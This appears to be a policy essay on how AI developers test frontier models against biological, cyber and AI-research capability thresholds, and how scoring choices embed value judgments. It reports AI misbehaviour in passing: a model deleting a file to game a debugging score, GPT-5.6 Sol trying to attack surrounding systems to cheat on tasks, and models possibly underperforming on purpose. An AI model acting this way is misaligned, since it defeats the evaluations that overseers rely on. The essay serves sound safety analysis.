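In an agent task, the model gets software tools and has to produce a finished piece of work. The three tasks in ABC-Bench are designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and assemble, disguising such an order to get it past DNA sellers' screening, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues paid biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience to attempt the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each. The biologists' mean scores were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. Every model tested beat the median biologist on all three tasks, and two got perfect scores on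 the robot task in every run.

The models did worst on the screening task, for which there is no published method. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models apply established biology well but are weaker at conceptual leaps. The human experts' low scores need careful interpretation, because the work required programming as well as biology and some of their errors were in the programming.

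The robot task is one of the few proxies anyone has checked against the real thing. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a physical robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than it had in simulation, so the proxy had understated what it could do with a little ordinary help. Their explanation is that the model didn't always check its own work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant passed error messages back to it until the program ran.

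Refusals can also hide ability. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, although the prompt concealed its purpose. That is a good sign for the models' safeguards, but the threshold refers to capability, which an outside tester with only the public version of a model can't measure if the model refuses.

Agent tasks are more useful than knowledge questions for judging a future in which the model does the work and the user only supervises, because a novice's ignorance matters less when the novice has little to do. But these tasks cover only work done at a computer or by robot, so they don't show whether a person could carry out the remaining steps by hand.

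### The largest laboratory trial

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with and without the model, so it comes closest to the wording of the non-expert standard. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

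The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked through five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They got no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

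The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, AI might have cut the novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

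The interval is so wide because the work proved much harder than expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Given how few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

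Whether the trial shows that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how much help counts as "significant", and the developers' frameworks don't give a number. If a developer had defined it as doubling a novice's success on a typical task, the trial would be inconclusive, because the estimate of 1.4 is below two but the range extends above it. If the developer had required a tripling, the trial would support ruling out significant help, at least for the models of mid-2025. An uplift threshold measures only what the model adds, so it does not account for the five people who completed the core tasks without AI.

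The tasks also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, because participants worked in one that was already fully equipped. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

Hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, may protect less against misuse than many readers concluded from this result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, concentrating on one planning step that needed only a computer. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at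 the bench may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56), and some of the failures came from bad advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers can't tell whether the people with faulty plans would have failed at the bench anyway, so 41 percent is an upper bound, and it would take a new trial to show how much the better advice helps. But the finding undermines using a 2025 null result to declare a 2026 model safe. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns biosecurity professionals more generally against relying on attackers' inexperience.

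A test's result can depend on whether its tasks are digital or physical. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI did better on computer-based work than both novices with only the internet and experts. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy on eight sets of digital tasks with Active Site's null result in the laboratory. Two developers applying the same threshold could therefore reach different conclusions. One that used only the digital tasks could reasonably conclude that its model gives novices significant help, while one that relied on the laboratory trial could conclude that nobody had shown this.

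A large uplift also doesn't necessarily mean a large risk. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. This is informed guesswork, but it suggests that the forecasters saw other obstacles between laboratory skill and an attack.

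Uplift trials are slow. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated biological tests, reasoning that the model was weaker than Mythos Preview, which the company had already judged to be below its higher threshold. Uplift trials therefore tend to inform judgments about a generation of models, while automated tests cover each release.

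### Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for weapons that nobody has made before. In version 3.1 of its policy, this threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)". Version 3.3 changed this on 26 May 2026 to models able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

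| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives significant help | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Which work counts | Making or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from design to dissemination |
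| How bad the harm is | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic (2026) said it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the revision a clarification of what it had always intended, and said its arguments that earlier models fell below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

The change is more than a "clarification" because it affects which evidence counts. Under the old wording, the obvious test was to give a team of experts a model and measure how much faster or better they worked, but the new wording requires testers to compare the model with the best specialists. Anthropic was already running tests of roughly this kind with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one of them, models analyse and design genetic sequences, and Dyno compares their results with those of 57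 people from the top of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th-percentile human at prediction but fell short of the 75th percentile at design.

Anthropic describes the Dyno sequence test as necessary but insufficient evidence that a model can design novel biological sequences. The company's other automated test for novel weapons also tests prediction from sequences. The threshold now explicitly includes formulation and dissemination, but the system card lists no automated test for either. The company relied heavily on a broader judgment. It had found Mythos Preview below the threshold because of limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue, and it reasoned that Opus 4.8 was even weaker.

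The objection to the new wording is that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. A team may fail because it lacks a world-leading specialist, but it may also fail because it works slowly, makes mistakes or can't work out why an experiment went wrong. A model that fixed the last three problems could make an attack much more likely and still stay below the threshold, because it wouldn't replace such a specialist. A model that did most of the work but left one stage to the team's own experts would also stay below it. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise to develop weapons. That was close to the central question under the old wording, but under the new wording it matters only if the model can take a specialist's place.

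The change has a reasonable defence. "Significantly help" is so vague that it might apply to any good research assistant, and a company can't use a threshold that every useful model crosses to decide when to do something new. The revision also lowered the required harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the threshold easier to cross in that respect. But the case for the revision depends on whether scarce specialists are the main barrier in weapons programmes, a factual assumption on which the definition is based. If that assumption is wrong, better tests of specialist skill won't correct it.

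In July 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It later reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach its higher threshold for these weapons.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra tests

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, depends on what a model can do itself, not on how much it helps a novice. Under OpenAI's August 2026 definition, a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. An exploit for an unknown flaw is called a zero-day exploit because the software's maker has had no time to fix the flaw.

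The wording requires the model to act without human intervention, so the natural tests are agent tasks rather than uplift trials. These tasks can be far more realistic than those in biology. A tester can install a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the model breaks into it.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one level below Critical. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it described three sets of evidence.

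- On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent.
- OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built its own version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported.
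- In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It turned them into attacks that got out of the browser's protective sandbox and gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

The benchmark results are indirect evidence, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and both benchmarks start from known ones. The two unreported flaws and the expert-led tests are much stronger evidence because they demonstrate the ability itself, and no biological test offers anything equivalent. If a model breaks into a hardened browser, there is little doubt that it has the ability. A failure would have been much less informative, since better elicitation might have changed the result.

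The evidence is still narrower than the threshold's wording. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but "critical systems" might also include the controllers in a power station or the equipment in a hospital, and OpenAI's announcement reports no tests on those. It also doesn't report a complete attack on a defended organisation, so the finding seems to rest on the threshold's first condition. OpenAI's description of the result was also a little looser than the threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), an OpenAI vice president told reporters that Astra could do this work "without a person guiding each step". That description allows a person to choose the target and set up the tools, which the threshold's "without human intervention" arguably doesn't. The finding therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence, but it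 erred on the side of caution because it led to stricter safeguards.

OpenAI's definition of Critical also leaves out other cyber dangers. For example, a model that helped a thousand gangs exploit old flaws in badly maintained networks could do great damage without meeting either condition, although OpenAI might still rate it High.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever its plans for release. Once Astra crossed the threshold, the company therefore had to show that its protections were good enough, and it used a different kind of test to do so. In one test, people tried to get the model to help with forbidden cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without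 its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

These results concern whether people can access Astra's abilities and whether the model would misuse them on its own, not how strong the abilities are. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, about one request in twelve still gets through, and a determined attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI's conclusion depends on the other protections, such as the filters that monitor the model's use.

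### The people who write the tasks

Much of the published evidence on Astra's cyberattack abilities came from tests that OpenAI designed or ran itself. Biological testing involves more outsiders, partly because few AI companies employ many virologists. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test and the DNA-screening test that Anthropic uses. It developed Anthropic's longer virology tasks with Deloitte, a consulting firm, and Signature Science, a contractor. Governments also build tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with SecureBio to make the one described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), and says it shares its findings with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

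The AI industry can help fund tests of its own models. The funders of Active Site's trial included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies whose models the trial used. Each of these two funders had one representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders were consulted on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The team also registered its main measure in advance and did not tell its analysts which participants were in which group. These precautions make it hard to bias the result in a sponsor's favor, but they offer less protection against a sponsor influencing the earlier choice of what to study, such as the decision to test novices rather than trained biologists.

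SecureBio is involved in much of this work. Its staff led ABC-Bench, which several major AI companies use, and took part in the reanalysis of Active Site's trial. Using the same tasks makes companies' results comparable, and few people have the right expertise. But apparently separate assessments may share the same omissions. If SecureBio's scientists overlook a route to a weapon, several developers and a government institute could all miss it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

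## How weights and pass marks carry value judgments

Testing gives a developer a success rate for each task. To decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed, the developer combines these rates and compares the result with a pass mark. Both steps depend on which mistakes the developer most wants to avoid, even though they look like arithmetic.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the hospital case, replaces its forty exercises with four longer tasks on the mock network. The model has to get in, spread to other machines, find the patient records, and lock them without setting off an alarm. Its success rates on these tasks are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Alder treats any score above 0.6 as crossing the threshold.

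### Combining four success rates

With equal weights, the model averages 0.65 and exceeds the threshold. One of Alder's engineers objects that locking the records is what hurts the hospital, so that task should carry half the weight and the other three should share the rest. With those weights, the model scores 0.5, which is below the threshold, even though its results on the four tasks haven't changed.

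The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building indexes that rank countries, says that weights "are essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. That includes equal weights, which Alder might defend as the neutral option. Equal weighting treats every item as worth the same, and it can hide the fact that nobody knows, or agrees on, what each item is worth.

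When all tasks have equal weight, the more tasks of one kind a test includes, the more that kind counts toward the average. If Alder's staff find break-in tasks easy to build and add three more like the first, with the same success rate of 0.9, the average rises to 0.76. If they add three more like the last, it falls to 0.46. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which sets out a method for deciding what governments should have ready for an AI crisis, acknowledges this problem in its own unweighted scoring, which it calls "a stance and not neutrality". Removing near-duplicates only partly helps, because two items can rise and fall together and still measure different things. In an example from the OECD, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but the statistics alone can't show whether an index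 should count them once or twice.

An average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Alder's model is poor at locking records, but its skill at breaking in raises its score. A geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product of the four rates) lets strengths compensate less, and it gives 0.56, which is below the pass mark.

| How Alder combines the rates | Score | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
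| Equal weights | 0.65 | Yes |
| Half the weight on the last task | 0.50 | No |
| Equal weights, three more break-in tasks | 0.76 | Yes |
| Equal weights, three more record-locking tasks | 0.46 | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | No |

*Making Intelligence* (2022), a comparison of AI benchmarks with IQ tests, argues that no choice of tasks or weights is free of ethical values. It contrasts SuperGLUE, which averages eight language tasks into one score for general language understanding, with HELM, whose designers chose language tasks for their social importance, reported many measures and described the list as incomplete. Publishing a single ranking can be reasonable when people need a simple answer, but that is also a choice. According to the OECD, a composite score can still be useful if its builders state their aims and show how the result changes under other plausible weights. Alder, for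 example, could publish the table above.

### Steps, routes and independence

Some of the disagreement about weights disappears once Alder asks what the four tasks represent. They are steps of one attack, so their success rates multiply, as in the formula for expected harm. A weighted average would make sense if they were separate attacks, with each weighted by the damage it does. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.10. The old pass mark of 0.6 doesn't apply to this combined probability, since a one-in-ten chance of losing a hospital's records may be far too high.

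Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. The assumption fails if some networks are badly defended throughout, because a model that gets past the first step is then probably facing an easy target. If the successes coincide as often as possible, the chance of a complete attack is 0.2, the rate for the hardest step. The chance can also be lower than 0.10, for example if the break-ins that work tend to alert the hospital. The four rates alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.2. Alder could avoid the assumption by having the model attempt the whole attack, but each attempt would cost more, so Alder could run fewer of them.

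Leaving out tasks can distort the result in either direction. Suppose Alder can't build the last task, just as biological testers can't release a pathogen to test that step. The remaining three steps give a chance of about 0.50, which overstates the danger fivefold. Now suppose Alder tests all four steps but overlooks the telephone trick, in which the model imitates a manager's voice, and this trick works with probability 0.9. If the two routes are independent, a gang that tries both succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.9), or about 0.91, while Alder reports 0.10. Even if they aren't independent, the gang's chance is at least 0.9, because the telephone route alone works that often.

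The right formula also depends on who is attacking. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a cybersecurity benchmark with two scoring methods. All-or-nothing scoring suits concerns about a model that acts alone, while the share of sub-tasks completed suits concerns about a model that helps people with parts of the work. If Alder's gang can lock the records itself 0.8 of the time, the model's weakness at that step offers little protection, and the chance of a complete attack rises to 0.40. How good gangs are at locking records is a factual question, but whether Alder should plan for skilled gangs, unskilled ones or a model acting alone depends partly on which danger it is willing to leave uncovered.

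### The cost of being wrong

Even if Alder knew that 0.10 was correct, it would still need to decide whether 0.10 is too much. A classic argument in the philosophy of science holds that evidence alone can't settle this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". A company needs much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

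Rudner set aside the more familiar point that values guide which problems scientists study, because an opponent can answer that this choice comes before the science begins. A developer could make the same argument about its list of harm domains, but not about the pass mark, which is part of the test.

A simple rule makes the role of costs explicit. Let p be the probability that the harm happens if Alder does nothing, L the loss that a safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. Alder should act when

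p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C / L.

Suppose exactly one gang will attempt the attack, so that p is 10 percent. If the loss is five times the cost of the safeguard, the line is at 20 percent and Alder needn't act. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the line drops to 5 percent and Alder should act, even though the test results are the same. These figures are for a safeguard that prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the line doubles, to 10 percent in the second case.

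Alder also has to decide whose losses to count. It bears most of C, through delays and lost customers, while hospitals and patients bear most of L. If the full loss is 20C but only 5C would ever reach Alder, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, a company looking after its own interests would put the line at 20 percent instead of the 5 percent that would be best for society.

Acting on a warning has costs too. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A false alarm that led to a pause like this would be expensive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf", and Gekker and colleagues add that people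 may stop trusting an overly strict test by the time a real danger appears.

### Jeffrey's reply and the value-free ideal

The opposing ideal is that scientists should report what they find and leave value judgments to whoever acts on the findings. The best-known reply to Rudner along these lines is Jeffrey (1956), *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor may want to use it on children and a vet on pet monkeys, and the same evidence could justify the second use but not the first. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would then be wrong for one of them, but both could use a probability.

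This is good advice for AI evaluators, but it has limits. Alder's results might interest its managers, an insurer, and a hospital deciding whether to pay for better backups, and each has a different ratio of C to L. If the evaluators publish the four success rates and the estimate of 0.10, each reader can set its own threshold.

Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 0.10 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.10, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. It seems fairly minor for evaluators. If they report 0.10 and the true figure is 0.12, few decisions would change, whereas a wrong verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" can reverse a release decision.

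Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raises a more serious difficulty. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods and classify data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Experts have examined the same slides of rat liver three times, first for the original study, then for the US Environmental Protection Agency and finally at the request of the paper industry, and they counted different numbers of tumours. In the last review, seven pathologists had to settle doubtful cases by majority vote. Treating every doubtful spot as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and treating every one as cancer will make it look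 more dangerous. Regulators who see only the totals can't correct for how the pathologists classified the doubtful spots.

Alder's graders also face doubtful cases. In some runs the model locks the records but sets off a minor alarm that a tired night shift might ignore. If the graders count those runs as successes, the rate for the last task might rise from 0.2 to 0.35, and the chance of a complete attack from 0.10 to 0.18. If the line is 15 percent, that decision alone would determine whether the model crosses it, and a reader who saw only the final probability wouldn't know that anyone had made it.

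Douglas argues that values can affect how much doubt a scientist tolerates but can't count as evidence, so a grader's fear of cyberattack isn't evidence about whether the alarm went off. She also supports blind grading, in which graders don't know which group a sample came from. Blinding didn't fully work for the rats, because the higher doses damaged the liver in ways a pathologist could recognise on the slide.

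Evaluators should also report the doubtful cases, as a defender of the value-free ideal could reply, but they can't report every choice behind a large test, and someone usually wants a short answer. Evaluators know that release decisions depend partly on their results, so they can foresee what an error would do, and Douglas holds scientists, like anyone else, responsible for the foreseeable effects of their errors. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Jeffrey's advice can therefore let someone else set the pass mark, but the evaluators still choose the tasks and do the grading.

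His proposal also requires a probability that somebody can justify, and the evidence may be too thin for some harms, such as those from biological weapons. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, Alder would add the safeguard whenever L exceeded C, however unlikely the attack. Jeffrey considered the rule far too cautious as a general policy, though he granted that it is sometimes wise and that nobody had explained when.

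### Scoring by difficulty

Developers can avoid averaging by sorting tasks by difficulty and measuring how far up the scale a model gets. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one such method. The paper is from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a company that tests AI models for security risks, where Gekker and colleagues worked. Testers run each evaluation several times, calculate the success rate at each level of difficulty and plot the rates as a curve, which usually starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero. They set a cut-off in advance, such as 10 percent, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

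Suppose Alder's four rates belonged to four levels of difficulty instead of four steps, and that the model succeeded 5 percent of the time at a fifth level. With a cut-off of 10 percent, the success rate falls below the cut-off between levels 4 and 5, so the model has reached level 4. With a cut-off of 50 percent, it has reached only level 3. If Alder's threat model puts the danger at level 4, the choice of cut-off determines whether the model counts as dangerous.

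The method has one clear advantage over an average, which is that adding easy tasks can't raise a model's level. Easy tasks affect only the success rate at the easy end of the curve. But Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, and the method needs judgment in several places.

Setting the cut-off involves a value judgment. A 10 percent success rate is alarming if a gang can attack a hundred hospitals, and much less so if the gang would be arrested after one failure. Gekker and colleagues make the general point that whether a 5 percent success rate on tasks makes a model dangerous depends on the threat model.

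Ranking the tasks by difficulty is also hard. Some testers measure difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve a task, but Gekker and colleagues note that certain code-breaking tasks take a long time only because a computer has to try a great many keys. Models also find shortcuts. In a debugging task where the score depended on matching the contents of a file, one model deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

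Someone then has to decide which capability levels create which dangers. Irregular assumes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each requiring a different combination of capabilities, and that a model poses the risk if it has any one of those combinations. This logic is right for Alder's two routes into the hospital, but it doesn't cover a route that nobody has listed.

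Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, rather than debate it after seeing the results. Agreeing beforehand is just as much a value judgment, but it stops people from choosing the threshold after they have seen whether the model reaches it.

### Elicitation and the burden of proof

Alder's success rates also depend on elicitation. If its engineers give the model three independent attempts at the last step instead of one, the success rate for that step rises from 0.2 to 0.49. The score that puts half the weight on the last task then rises from 0.50 to 0.64, which crosses the pass mark, and the chance of a complete attack rises from 0.10 to about 0.25. Allowing three attempts may be fair if a gang can rehearse on its own copy of the software, but may be unfair if the first failure alerts the hospital.

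*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as only a lower bound on what a model can do. The gap between the result and the model's actual capability can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The reviewers scored this promise 75 percent and noted that the developer hadn't said what those resources were.

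More elicitation and stronger tests cost money, so at some point evaluators have to stop. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers when a cheaper evaluation is as good as a more burdensome one. It concludes that when the evidence is incomplete, deciding whether the remaining difference matters requires a normative judgment.

When the results are unclear, the verdict goes against whoever has the burden of proof. Suppose Alder has the model attempt the whole attack 20 times and it succeeds twice. The estimate is again 0.10, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. Suppose also that the line is 20 percent, which falls inside that interval. If safeguards apply only once someone has shown that the model is above the line (a rule-in), Alder can release it without them. If safeguards apply unless Alder shows that the model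 is below the line (a rule-out), Alder has to apply them.

Ruling out a capability also takes more testing as the stakes rise. If the model fails every time, Alder needs 14 attempts to exclude a success rate of 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, and 59 to exclude one of 5 percent. Excluding 5 percent with 99 percent confidence takes 90 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before running a test, laboratories work out what a clean result would entitle them to claim. It compares current practice with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and names thalidomide as one of the failures that followed. Douglas's rat example illustrates the same problem. A group of 50 animals is too small to reveal a 1 percent increase in cancer, so a dose that looks harmless may have effects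 the study couldn't detect.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety. OpenAI has moved in this direction. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

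Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes most sense when a missed danger would be far worse than a false alarm. It can backfire if the developer also runs the tests, because a rule-out requires low scores and weak elicitation produces low scores. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that some models can even underperform on purpose. A developer that wants to claim a rule-out therefore has to show both that it searched hard enough and that it found little. The paper recommends that developers publish their elicitation conditions with their results, and that independent testers get the resources to try what the developer could not.

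## Deciding when AI research counts as automated

The claim that a model lacks a given capability gets harder to defend as models improve, and Anthropic has had particular trouble defending it for automated AI research. It changed the threshold for that capability five times between 2023 and 2026, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the current version.

### A yardstick with six versions

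The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help, but none for AI research. The threshold was based on tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours, and the policy specified placeholder tasks to represent them. Anthropic later tested its models on different tasks without amending the policy. In October 2024 it listed this among the ways it had not followed the letter of the policy, though it maintained that the policy was ambiguous and that the new tasks were a stronger test. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best.

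Anthropic rewrote the rules that month. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had decided that the autonomy abilities, at the levels it first set, did not require stronger safeguards. It demoted them to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, and added a threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because they changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to use the best evaluations they had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This probably led to better tests, but it gave the employees who ran the evaluations more control over which tasks counted.

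In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

| In force from | What would cross the line |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomy tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours |
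| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Automating entry-level research (lower level) or dramatically accelerating effective scaling (higher level) |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clearer statement that it refers to capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress in a way that points to further acceleration |

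The entry-level standard lasted eleven months. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy required only if a model met the standard. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level standard and kept a version of the higher one.

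Readers of the new wording pointed out that "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year could mean doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and Anthropic chose doubled progress. On its website, Anthropic says that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's change log it describes "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

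The July revision covered a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas are getting scarce, but AI systems make up the whole difference. The pace then stays constant, although it is double what it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. That aim is coherent, but it means a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace stayed the same.

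Each revision fixed a real defect, and Anthropic published its reasons, but the revisions also removed standards as models got close to them. The record doesn't settle how much the defects and the models' progress each influenced the company. Anthropic now has no lower threshold that would come into force before research accelerates dramatically. Version 3.4 says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, but doesn't add any.

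### Why doubled productivity is not enough

Under version 3.4, either substitution or acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Substitution means that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. Acceleration requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

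Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the developer has doubled its pace if it achieves that in one year.

Suppose computing power still only triples. The algorithms then have to become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast as before, and researchers have to speed up by more than that, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally:

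rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

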